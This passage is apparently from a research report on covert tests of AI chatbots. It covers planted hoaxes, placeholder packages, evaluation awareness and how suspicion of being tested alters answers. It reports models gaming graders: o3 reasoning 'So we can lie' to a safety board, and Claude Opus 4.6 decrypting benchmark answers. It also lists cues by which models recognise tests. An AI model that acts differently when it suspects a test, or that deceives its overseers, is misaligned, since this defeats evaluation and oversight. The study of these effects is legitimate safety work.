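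Arranged by date, the reported answers look like this:

| When | What the public could know | Reported answers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Blog posts, and from 26 April the first paper | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treated the disease as real |
| 2026, shortly before the Nature report | Both papers and the journal article | Perplexity called it an emerging disease; ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe, then days later allowed that it might exist |
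| After the Nature report | The hoax, in many news stories | Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT called it not a real disease, and did not suggest it for dark circles or sore, itchy eyes |

In the middle row, ChatGPT called the disease probably invented in answers that Nature collected for its report, so the report can't have been the cause. This weakens the obvious reading of the other two rows. ChatGPT reversed itself a few days later, according to outlets including IVBG.ru (*Ученые придумали болезнь, а ИИ убедил весь мир в ее реальности*). Models also had two years to improve between the first row and the second, and a better model might have noticed the Starfleet Academy without anyone's help.

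The last row comes from Straight Arrow News, whose reporters questioned three chatbots but didn't report how many times they repeated the questions. They asked about dark circles and sore eyes in general, whereas Osmanovic Thunström got chatbots to name bixonimania only by ruling out the alternatives one at a time. The chatbots may therefore have left out the disease partly because the reporters' questions were easier to answer without it.

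No controlled comparison exists. Researchers would need to plant two invented diseases of the same kind at the same time and disclose only one of them. If the same model then stopped presenting the disclosed disease as real but still presented the other as real, disclosure would be the likely cause. If it stopped presenting either as real, the model or its search tool had probably improved.

### The hot-dog article

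The second experiment produced results much faster. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website about the technology journalists who are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, based on the 7.5 hot dogs he claimed to have eaten at a South Dakota championship that has never taken place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

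A day is far too short for training, so the chatbots must have found the page through search. Futurism says the trick exploits questions whose answers are missing from the training data. Almost nobody had written about hot-dog-eating journalists before, so Germain's page had no competition. The refund sting faces more competition, because an airline's own site and thousands of others address Marta's question.

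Claude did not repeat the claim. According to Germain's account in dev.ua, it was not fooled, but Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* leaves open whether it was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page. The answers alone can't separate these explanations. A canary token in the page might have separated them if Claude had repeated the token while expressing doubt about the claim.

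Some chatbots suspected a joke. According to dev.ua, Germain responded by adding "this is not satire" to his article, and after a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. If the new sentence was the cause, a page's description of itself can raise or lower an adviser's suspicion, even when the description is false. But Germain changed the page only once and reported no numbers. The page was also getting older and had probably spread to more search indexes in the meantime.

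A chatbot can suspect that a web page is a joke without suspecting that it is being tested. It doubts the page's author, but may still take the person asking for an ordinary user who deserves a straight answer. The question alone can also make a chatbot suspect a test, even when there is no planted page to find. For Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots*, a reporter asked about a saying that existed nowhere on the web, and Claude replied that if this was a test of whether it would fabricate a definition, it wouldn't.

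After the BBC ran Germain's story, Gizmodo repeated the question. Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When the reporter pressed further, it mentioned a case of misinformation about an unnamed journalist. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of other well-known reporters. When asked for real information, it named Germain, dismissed the claim as coming from one misleading or humorous source, and linked to his article and several follow-ups.

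### Learning about a hoax and looking it up

An adviser can learn about a disclosed hoax either in training or by searching during the conversation and retrieving the news. ChatGPT's links show that it had searched. An answer from Grok, which a reader posted on 25 February 2026 under *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), shows that Grok had too. Grok called the article deliberately fake and described how Germain had shown that other chatbots took it for fact. The hoax was only weeks old, so no model could plausibly have learned all that in training.

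It is less clear why the chatbots called bixonimania unreal after the Nature report. They probably had access to search and could easily have found the withdrawal notice and news stories, but they may also have been able to recognise a joke paper unaided. A reporter could have partly separated these explanations by asking the same model with search switched off. If its training data ended before April 2026 and it still rejected the disease, the news was not the reason.

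The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse a planted fact. If a model has to search for news of the hoax, the news will affect only some conversations, and search records can help estimate the resulting error. If the news was in the model's training data, that information is present in every conversation, even with search switched off, and the same stories will probably be in the training data of its successors. Google may also have blocked the hot-dog answer manually, which an outside tester could not distinguish from the effects of search or training.

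Disclosure doesn't always spoil a planted claim, though. Germain had published a second false article, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and it attracted much less attention. In a Scientific American interview after the BBC story, the host searched for the traffic police who were best at hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview praised an invented sergeant in Portland and an invented officer in Miami. Both articles had the same author, website and style, so whatever had stopped Google from repeating the first did not apply to everything on Germain's site.

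Publicity can even strengthen a false claim. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but a chatbot kept naming him as the champion. Germain thinks the BBC story helped him, because it repeated the claim to debunk it and so gave search engines another page about it. Earlier, in June 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Google's AI answers, already notorious for advising people to put glue on pizza, had given the same advice again and cited a Business Insider article about the blunder.

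News coverage also adds errors. Aicentral's *Bixonimania* traces a viral thread from May 2026 which stated that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease. The 40 million figure was OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health every day. An adviser that retrieved the thread would learn that bixonimania is a hoax, but the same passage would give it a false figure for how far the hoax had spread.

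News coverage of a sting's endpoint can skew the results in either direction. In some conversations, the AI adviser will give a warning that it would not have given a real user about a real scam. In others, it may give more confident advice because more pages now mention the address. Taking the endpoint down would not undo this, because indexed copies long outlast a page and the news stories would remain.

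### Packages under names that models invented

A problem similar to Marta's refund address occurs in software. Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a programmer asks an AI model how to do something, the answer often includes a command that installs a package by name, and sometimes that package doesn't exist. Anyone can then register the name, including a criminal who uses it to publish harmful code.

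Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked every recommended package against the registries. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended did not exist. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

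A placeholder is useful only if the model gives the same wrong name again. To measure how often this happens, the team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Researchers planning an endpoint this way can therefore find names that a model repeats reliably, but they have to run each prompt many times to distinguish those names from one-off inventions.

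Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had already registered such a name, as he described in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024). Models kept telling programmers to install "huggingface-cli", a tool of the AI company Hugging Face. The tool exists, but its package has a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the name huggingface-cli to PyPI and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months (The Register reported more than 15,000 at the time). He also found the wrong command in the installation instructions of a research project at Alibaba.

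The placeholder package experiment is the closest existing parallel to a tracked web page that measures whether people follow a model's advice. The model gives wrong advice, the researcher owns the thing it wrongly recommends, and a harmless counter goes up when somebody follows the advice. An install is stronger evidence of this than a click on a link, because a person may open a page just to look, whereas installing a package normally puts its code on the machine. The bixonimania papers and the hot-dog article showed what chatbots would repeat, but not whether anyone acted on it.

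The download count is still a poor measure of how many people installed the package, because registries also serve mirrors, which copy every package, and security scanners, which download new ones to look for harmful code. Lanyado tried to allow for this by registering a second empty package under a nonsense name that no person or model would have a reason to install. Its downloads gave him an estimate of the background traffic. A sting could use the same kind of control and subtract its count.

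However, a package with a nonsense name can't be used to count downloads by every kind of machine. Many companies use build servers, which reinstall all of a project's packages whenever a programmer changes the code. If one person copies the wrong command into a project, its server may download the package named in that command dozens of times a day, but no build server would request the nonsense package. Thirty thousand downloads in three months is about 330 a day, which seven projects could produce by each reinstalling the package 50 times a day.

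Even the human installs may not have come from an AI answer. People could have copied the command from the Alibaba project or guessed it, because huggingface-cli was the real name of the command that users typed once they had the tool. Lanyado also couldn't turn the download count into a rate of uptake without knowing how many programmers had received the wrong name from a model, which neither he nor PyPI could see. The refund sting avoids this problem because the researchers hold the conversations themselves.

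AI agents that write and run code make the count still harder to interpret. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security reported on "react-codeshift", a package name that a model had apparently made up by merging the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name was in instruction files for coding agents, which programmers had copied into 237 public code repositories. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. An agent that follows such a file may install the package without anyone having read its name. These installs belong in a separate count when a sting is meant to measure whether people believe an adviser.

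### Which came first, the answer or the endpoint

Germain's experiment was meant to expose chatbots to his planted facts, so he had to publish his article before any of them could repeat it. With a placeholder package, the researcher registers the name only after a model has invented it, so the placeholder cannot have influenced the model's first answer. The same is true of the unregistered web addresses in Unit 42's data.

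This protection ends when the researcher registers the name. Suppose a model is about to recommend huggingface-cli and looks it up on PyPI before answering. Before Lanyado registered the name, the lookup would have failed and the model could have corrected itself. The placeholder removes that warning because the lookup now succeeds, and the measured rate of confident false guidance goes up. People lose the warning too, since they no longer get an error message when they try the command.

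The registry page can also lower the rate. If it describes the package as a security researcher's placeholder, an adviser that reads it will probably tell the user not to install the package. A page with no author or documentation might have the same effect. Which influence is larger depends on how many advisers check only whether the name exists and how many read the page. No published study has separated the two.

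Lanyado published his findings in March 2024, and a search for huggingface-cli can now turn up press articles about packages that AI models invent. Later models may also have learned the example in training, much as they can memorise benchmark questions. If a newer model stops recommending that package, this is weak evidence that it invents fewer packages, because it may only have learned that this one is well known.

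The refund sting goes through the same stages. The adviser's answers before the researchers register the address show how often it confidently gives false guidance, before the endpoint could affect them. If that rate changes after registration, with the same questions and the same model, the change is a first indication of the endpoint's effect. The comparison is imperfect because the provider may update the product in between. Once the researchers publish the address, it is no longer useful for later rounds, and they would need a new wrong address from the newer model's answers.

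### Planting falsehoods where others can find them

The main ethical objection to planted facts is that they reach more than the chatbots under test. According to the first bixonimania paper, doctors often mistake the disease for conjunctivitis, and most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Someone with a real eye infection who got this advice from a chatbot could have bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor. The papers stayed online for almost two years. Nobody knows how many people received the advice, and the OECD entry classifies the affair as misleading to users.

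The hoax also harmed scholars. Three dermatologists lost a publication because its reference list contained the fake disease. They should have read what they cited, but they had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The Preprints.org Editorial Office (2026) responded to coverage of Osmanovic Thunström's hoax, without naming her, in *Preprints in the Age of AI*. It objected that fabricated submissions could undermine trust in scientific communication and strain a system that exists to support open exchange.

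She replies in Scientific American that the team consulted physicians, patients and others to make the disease and its release as harmless as possible. She adds that people with malicious aims could use the same route, which is a reason to expose it. Her first point is partly convincing, because a mild eyelid complaint is a better choice than a fake cancer, and Gemini's advice to see an ophthalmologist would have done patients little harm. But consulting people beforehand does not protect a stranger who comes across the disease two years later. The team could have limited the damage by admitting in the abstract that the disease was invented, since chatbots and hurried scholars were most likely to pick it up there, although that might have ended the experiment.

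Placeholders are easier to defend than invented facts. The model has already produced the false claim, an empty package does nothing, and holding the name keeps an attacker from taking it. The refund page has the same advantages, and it can immediately tell human visitors that it isn't the airline's. But with a placeholder, an install or page load succeeds where an error would have stopped the user.

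Germain dealt with the objection by picking a subject that hardly anyone would act on. He got permission from the real colleagues he named, and he didn't call himself the best technology reporter because that might not have been ethical. A sting that measures uptake can't use a subject like his, because it needs advice that people have a reason to follow.

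## Evidence from recognition experiments: which cues make a model suspect a test

The chatbots in the field experiments sometimes doubted a planted page, but their answers rarely showed whether they also suspected a test. Other researchers have measured that suspicion directly. Most studied software agents in artificial scenarios, not chatbots answering someone like Marta, so their results only partly apply to a sting. They also used different measures of suspicion, each of them incomplete.

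### Asking the model

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to come from a test, then compared the answers with each item's real origin. The items came from 61 datasets and included benchmarks, real conversations and transcripts of agents at work.

They summarised the results as an AUC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test item as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models and people both did better with agent transcripts than with chats, which suggests that a chat-based test like the refund sting is slightly harder to recognise. Models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test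 was for.

According to the summary in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), the features that gave tests away in the study included specialised vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges. A covert test can avoid all of these. But the models in the study are now several generations old, so the 0.83 figure probably understates how well current models can recognise tests.

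A model that can tell tests from real conversations when asked may never raise the question unprompted. Nguyen and colleagues point out that asking can also create the suspicion researchers want to measure, because it introduces the idea of a test. If a tester ended Marta's conversation by asking whether the adviser had suspected anything, a "yes" would be weak evidence that it had. If the product remembers past chats, the question could also make the adviser suspect a test in the next conversation on that account.

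### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for suspicion without mentioning a test to the model. The crudest method is a keyword search. For *Instrumental Choices* (2026), researchers searched the text of 1,680 agent runs for terms such as "evaluator" and "simulation", then read the matches. Most were ordinary task language, such as references to a program in the scenario that evaluated reports.

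*Value Leakage* (2026) instead used a second model to grade the reasoning for awareness of a test. The scale starts at 1, for no sign of awareness. A 5 means the model recognises a test with reasonable confidence, and a 7 means the awareness is central to its reasoning and clearly shapes what it does. A remark that the situation looks artificial counts as awareness. The word "test" does not always count, since a model helping a programmer or a doctor will use it routinely.

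Both methods can miss suspicion that a model expresses in unfamiliar words. While OpenAI was training o3, the model came to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or supervising it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, who describe this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), spotted the terms only through extensive manual reading. They study metagaming, which is broader than evaluation awareness and covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story.

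One of their scenarios tests whether a model will falsify logs. Late in one stage of training, o3 engaged in metagaming in 54.9% of runs, compared with 2.7% for the released model. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about the grader or had only stopped writing about it. Testers who use a consumer app have even less evidence, because the app often shows them only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

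### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that works on the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. It can detect that the model is aware of being tested even when the model never says so. Nguyen and colleagues built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

To build the simplest probe, the researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions about whether it was being evaluated, once with "yes" filled in as the answer and once with "no". They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions to get a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how strongly the model's activity points in that direction. The researchers trained probes on six datasets, at each of the model's 80 layers, and kept the best layer for each dataset.

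The six remaining probes had AUCs between 0.642 and 0.829. The simplest one, at 0.816, did clearly better than a random direction (0.517) or a classifier that used only prompt length (0.584). These scores are probably a little too high, because the team picked the best layers using the same prompts it used to calculate the scores.

The team then ran the simplest probe on four collections of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. It classed 37% of the prompts in one collection as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the first collection seemed less test-like because its prompts are concise and describe realistic situations. Marta's message is also concise and realistic.

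A high score on the probe doesn't necessarily mean that the model believes it is being tested. Some maths questions from real users also scored as test-like, because they resemble benchmark questions. When the team pushed Llama's activity along the direction the probe had found, its behaviour hardly changed, so Llama may not act on whatever the probe picks up.

Outsiders can't run a probe on ChatGPT or Claude because they have no access to the models' internal activity. When they covertly test a commercial product, they have only its visible reasoning, if any, and whatever the developers publish.

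### How often current models suspect a test

Published rates of models suspecting a test have risen fast. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

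In the highest figure reported, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published the figure in December 2026 alongside *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gives this figure and also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

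Part of the increase from 13% to 96% comes from differences in what the researchers counted. A model whose reasoning mentions that it might be in a test shows weaker suspicion than one that tells the tester it is being tested. AISI's figure also covers only one test.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because Anthropic counts something narrower. In its audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

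A transcript scores 6 only if the model's awareness of the test is linked to a concrete choice, so the 43% excludes every transcript in which the model recognised the test but did not change its behaviour. cheema complains that the published results leave the overall rate of recognition unclear. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic concedes in a 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

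*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card as stating that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, but gives no rate. Chinese models recognise tests too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% on evaluation awareness and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating it. Neo Research and Anthropic used different tests, so the 60% doesn't show that Kimi is more aware of being tested than Claude.

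These numbers come mostly from tests of whether a model behaves well under temptation, so they can't be used to predict how often a model would suspect the refund sting. Over the stage of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests but stayed at zero in tests of ability. A question about an airline refund contains no secret logs, review board or threat to shut the model down, so it should arouse less suspicion than an alignment test.

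### Suspicion in real use

Models also suspect tests where there are none. In a covert test, this suspicion can affect the answers real users get too, so it can distort the comparison between testers and real users only to the extent that the model suspects testers more.

The best figures come from OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations drawn from anonymised records of real use of the programming agent Codex. In the test, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, depending on the model. In real use they did so in 4.6% to 23.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

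These ranges imply that each of the six models was at least 2.4 times (57.0 ÷ 23.5) and at most 18 times (83.7 ÷ 4.6) as likely to state a suspicion in the test as in real use. So the models do tell the two apart, but they also raise many false alarms.

Earlier in 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya had found far less suspicion in real use, confirming metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two results are compatible because Hsu and Arnesen looked for real situations that resembled their safety test, in which an agent runs into a warning, while the earlier samples came from general traffic and included only cases that a person had checked. Marta's question looks much more like general traffic. If ordinary users' refund questions almost never make the adviser think of a test, then nearly all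 the suspicion in a sting would be beyond what ordinary use produces.

### Cues that an endpoint could supply

No published experiment seems to have changed only a web address, a domain or a fetched page and then measured whether the model suspected a test. The closest is a quick trial in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), where adding one sentence to the prompt cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. But that sentence stated outright that the environment was part of a benchmark, and the trial measured cheating rather than suspicion.

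The report's central claim, that a tracked page can make the adviser suspect a test, is therefore inferred from evidence about other cues. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, names three cues that more capable models are better at spotting: inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. A model may also recognise a test described in its training data.

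Inconsistent tool responses are mainly a laboratory problem. In many tests, a second language model simulates the tools by inventing what a search or a file would have returned. These invented results can contradict each other, and OpenAI warns that this can reveal that the setting is artificial even when the task came from a real user. A covert test of a consumer product avoids this problem because the adviser's search tool and the web are both real.

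An endpoint can still produce inconsistencies. If the researchers rewrite the refund page, the adviser might read the old copy at step 3 and the new one at step 4. Or it might find a working page on a domain that no search result mentions. But real tools are sometimes inconsistent too. A commenter on *predicting llm safety before release by simulating*, a LessWrong post about OpenAI's simulations, says that models mention evaluation when a tool returns an error or when somebody has edited a file since they last read it, both in real use and in simulations. The commenter thinks this is why models mentioned tests more often in real use than in simulations without simulated tools.

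The evidence on synthetic text comes from a model's internal activity, which researchers can split into features that each tend to be active when a particular concept is present. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, features for "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists "machine generated text" among the features that did so. Transformer reports that when Anthropic suppressed features of this kind, the model mentioned tests much less often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Anthropic changed the model's activity directly.

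A refund page or Marta's message might activate the same features if a chatbot had written it. However, the example Transformer describes used emails in a staged blackmail plot, in which much more than the prose was fake. Plenty of genuine companies also let a chatbot write their web pages, so an adviser that treated machine-written text as a sign of a test would usually be wrong.

Obstacles seem to raise suspicion in agent tests. In *Instrumental Choices*, the clear statements of suspicion came mostly from a Gemini Pro model, in runs where the scenario had put an obstacle in its way. A chat about a refund has no such obstacle, but it can contain something that looks just as deliberately placed. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus was searching a text for information when it found a statement that didn't belong there and remarked, without prompting, that this was probably a test. Nguyen and colleagues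 cite the episode as an early spontaneous case of evaluation awareness. It is also the closest known parallel to a suspicious web page, because the clue was in the material the model was reading, not in the user's request.

The refund page could look out of place because it is harmless. It has a plausible address for airline refunds but sells nothing and asks for nothing, while a criminal who owned the address would ask for a card number. Because the page is hard to explain as either a business or a fraud, the adviser could infer that somebody put it there to see what happens.

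### Canary strings and memorised tests

A model can recognise a test by name if it has read about it, even if the association is imprecise. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5, the model sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation, Redwood Research. OpenAI's researchers similarly found that o3 mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in their scenarios and seemed to use it for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. A lab's name on an endpoint could therefore make a model suspect a test even if it had never read about the study.

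Benchmark developers try to keep their questions out of training data by putting a canary string, a long random identifier, in every file of the benchmark. Anyone who collects training data can search for the string and delete the documents that contain it. Unlike the canary tokens in Seiden and colleagues' study, a canary string is the same for every visitor, and it has to be conspicuous for this filtering to work.

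Canary strings fail if AI developers don't filter for them, or if somebody copies the questions to another website without the string. BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022, carries a well-known canary string, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the benchmark had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data.

When the filtering fails, a model that has seen the string many times beside test questions in training can learn that text near it belongs to a test. The model may not need to remember the identifier, because the standard notice around it says in plain English that benchmark data should never appear in training data. Even a model that reads this notice for the first time can work out what kind of file it is reading.

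BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, shows another way a marker can backfire. Its developers encrypted the questions and answers to keep search engines from indexing them in readable form, and used the canary string as the password. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that identified its benchmark during a web search, tried to find the answers online and decrypt the evaluation data, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. The encryption kept the answers out of ordinary search results, but an agent that knew the benchmark's name and could read its published code could still get them.

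Researchers who run a sting could put a canary string on the refund page to keep future models from learning the address, but the string would identify the page as test material to any adviser that fetched it. Without the string, newer models may learn in training what the address is for, as may already have happened with huggingface-cli.

### How much suspicion an odd page justifies

How much a cue should raise an adviser's suspicion depends on how often the cue also appears in real conversations. Suppose 1% of an adviser's conversations are tests, and a cue appears in 20% of the tests and 1% of the real conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, the cue would appear in 20 of the 100 tests and 99 of the 9,900 real conversations. An adviser that sees the cue should therefore put the chance of a test at 20 ÷ 119, or about 17%.

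If a second cue is just as telling and independent of the first, both cues appear on average in 4 of the 100 tests and about 1 (0.99) of the 9,900 real conversations. A conversation with both cues therefore has a 4 ÷ 4.99, or about 80%, chance of being a test. Each independent cue multiplies the odds of a test by the cue's strength, meaning how many times more likely the cue is in a test than in real use. Here each cue is 20 times more likely in a test, so the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99 with the first cue, and to 400 to 99 with the second.

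An odd page on its own is unlikely to have a strength of 20, because abandoned and half-finished websites look much the same. Some websites even serve fake pages to AI crawlers. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, introduced a tool called AI Labyrinth in March 2025 that does this. When it detects a bot crawling a website without permission, it can lead the bot into a series of machine-written pages through links that human visitors can't see. The pages contain true but irrelevant facts, and they waste the crawler's time. They also help Cloudflare identify the crawler, since hardly any person would follow such links several pages deep.

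To the adviser, such a decoy looks much like an endpoint, though it has nothing to do with a study of advice. Its text is synthetic, it has no clear purpose, and the links to it are hidden, as they were in Seiden and colleagues' study. An adviser that fetches only the address Marta pasted is unlikely to reach one, but a crawler that builds a search index might, and the adviser could then receive the indexed copy. Nobody has published a count of how often this happens, so we don't know how strongly an odd page suggests a test.

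The next table gives the chance of a test after different cues, using invented strengths. An odd page might have a strength of 2, and a published study plan containing the refund address might have one of 1,000 or more, because such a document hardly ever exists without a study.

| Chance of a test before any cue | One cue of strength 2 | One cue of strength 20 | Two independent cues of strength 20 | One cue of strength 1,000 |
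|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 69% | 98% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 17% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 29% | 50% |

The fourth column is easy to misuse because cues from the same endpoint are rarely independent. New domains tend to have thin pages, few search results and no contact details, whether they belong to a researcher or a new shop. Suppose the adviser has already seen a thin page, a cue of strength 20 in this example, and then finds that no other website mentions the domain. If the second cue is only twice as likely for a thin page in a test as for other thin pages, the chance of a test rises from 17% to 29%, not to the 80% it would reach if the cues were independent. A cue from the endpoint and a cue from Marta's message are closer to independent, so a thin page combined with a story that sounds scripted should worry the researchers more than two oddities on the same page.

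A model's starting suspicion, before it sees any cues, matters as much as the cues. The real share of covert tests among refund questions is probably far below 1%, which would put an adviser that reasoned well in the bottom row or lower. But models don't do this calculation, and their suspicion need not match the real share. A model trains on huge numbers of artificial, automatically graded tasks, so it may treat tests as fairly common. A high starting suspicion would fit the 4.6% to 23.5% of real Codex cases in which OpenAI's models stated that they were being evaluated. If a model starts at 10%, a single cue of strength 20 makes a test the more likely explanation.

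## Evidence from behavioural comparisons: how suspicion changes an answer

An adviser that has decided Marta is probably a tester could answer her in several ways, which would bias the result of a sting in different directions. The last column of this table compares the measured rate with the rate for real users who ask the same thing.

| What the suspicious adviser does | Example from the refund sting | Measured rate of confident false guidance |
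|---|---|---|
| Becomes cautious | It looks the address up again, or tells Marta to check the airline's own site first | Too low |
| Treats the question as an exam and guesses | It names one address without a caveat, although it is unsure | Too high |
| Takes the scene for fiction | It plays along and skips the checking, since nobody can lose any money | Too high |
| Takes a strange page for an attack | It ignores whatever the page says | Too low or too high, depending on the page |
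| Carries on as usual | It gives the answer it would have given anyone | Correct |

An adviser that suspects a covert test may become more cautious in two ways, which the test should distinguish. It may look up the address again and replace the wrong one with the right one, which is better advice. Or it may keep the wrong address and add a stock caveat, so that the answer no longer counts as confident false guidance. Marta's volunteer may open the address anyway, so suspicion could lower the rate of false guidance and leave uptake almost unchanged. The adviser may also accuse Marta of testing it and refuse to help, and a refusal contains no false guidance.

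The way developers score models gives a reason to expect guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an address can expect 0.3 points for naming it and 0 for admitting doubt, so guessing gives the higher expected score. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model should abstain. In general, if a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*.

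This argument is about habits that models learn from such scoring, and those habits also affect their answers to real users. Guessing would bias the result of a covert test only if the adviser guessed more when it suspected a test, and that would depend on how it expected its answers to be scored.

The fourth row refers to prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a web page or file to give orders to any AI that reads it. Developers train models to ignore such orders. If the refund page states that it doesn't belong to the airline, an adviser that dismisses the whole page as an attack loses this correct information and may go on recommending the address. If the page instead looked like the airline's own, dismissing it would remove a false confirmation and make Marta safer.

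### A wrong guess about the purpose of the test

Hsu and Arnesen compared real use of Codex with a safety test that checks whether an agent respects warnings it comes across in its work. Infobae reports that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In the test, the models also expressed far more suspicion that they were being evaluated. If suspicion had made them more careful, they should have respected warnings more often in the test than in real use.

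Hsu and Arnesen compared success rates according to what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting injected instructions. The overall rate was 46.1%.

The two tests require opposite behaviour. In an injection test, an agent should distrust text it finds along the way and stick to the user's original task. But a warning in a file or a tool's output is also text found along the way, so a model that treats the task as an injection test will ignore the warning and fail the test it is really in. The model had recognised a test in both groups of attempts, yet their success rates were 38.5 points apart, so awareness alone would not have predicted which way the behaviour would change.

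Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap. If all attempts had succeeded as often as those with the correct guess, the overall rate would have risen by 15.2 points, which is more than the smallest of the six gaps but less than half of the largest.

Even this calculation assumes that the guess caused the behaviour. The behaviour may partly have caused the guess, because an agent that has already taken a warning seriously is likely to write that the test is about warnings. Some warnings may also have been plainer than others, making it easier both to guess the test's purpose and to comply. OpenAI says only that a model's idea of what the test measures can help explain the gap.

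The matching is another weak point, because the test cases and the real cases are only roughly alike, as Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge. A real warning may come with a project history that makes its importance obvious, and a model would then do better in real use even if suspicion of a test had no effect on its answers. All six gaps are in the same direction, but a single flaw in the matching could cause that. The sample is also small, with six models from one company.

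### Reasoning about the grader

Metagaming includes cases where a model tries to please a grader without deciding that it is in a test. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters don't have. Schoen and Nitishinskaya stress that a metagaming model may be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it may recognise a test of its alignment and conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when it actually rewards refusing a dangerous one.

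Published excerpts of reasoning from OpenAI's o3, taken from late in one stage of its training, show the model behaving quite differently in two scenarios. In one, it was told not to use code for its calculations. It reasoned that whoever inspected the conversation would see any code it ran, and decided to obey. In the other, a safety board wanted a copy of survey answers that the model had already submitted in private. The model inferred that the board couldn't check the copy, wrote "So we can lie", and then began to worry about a hidden evaluation.

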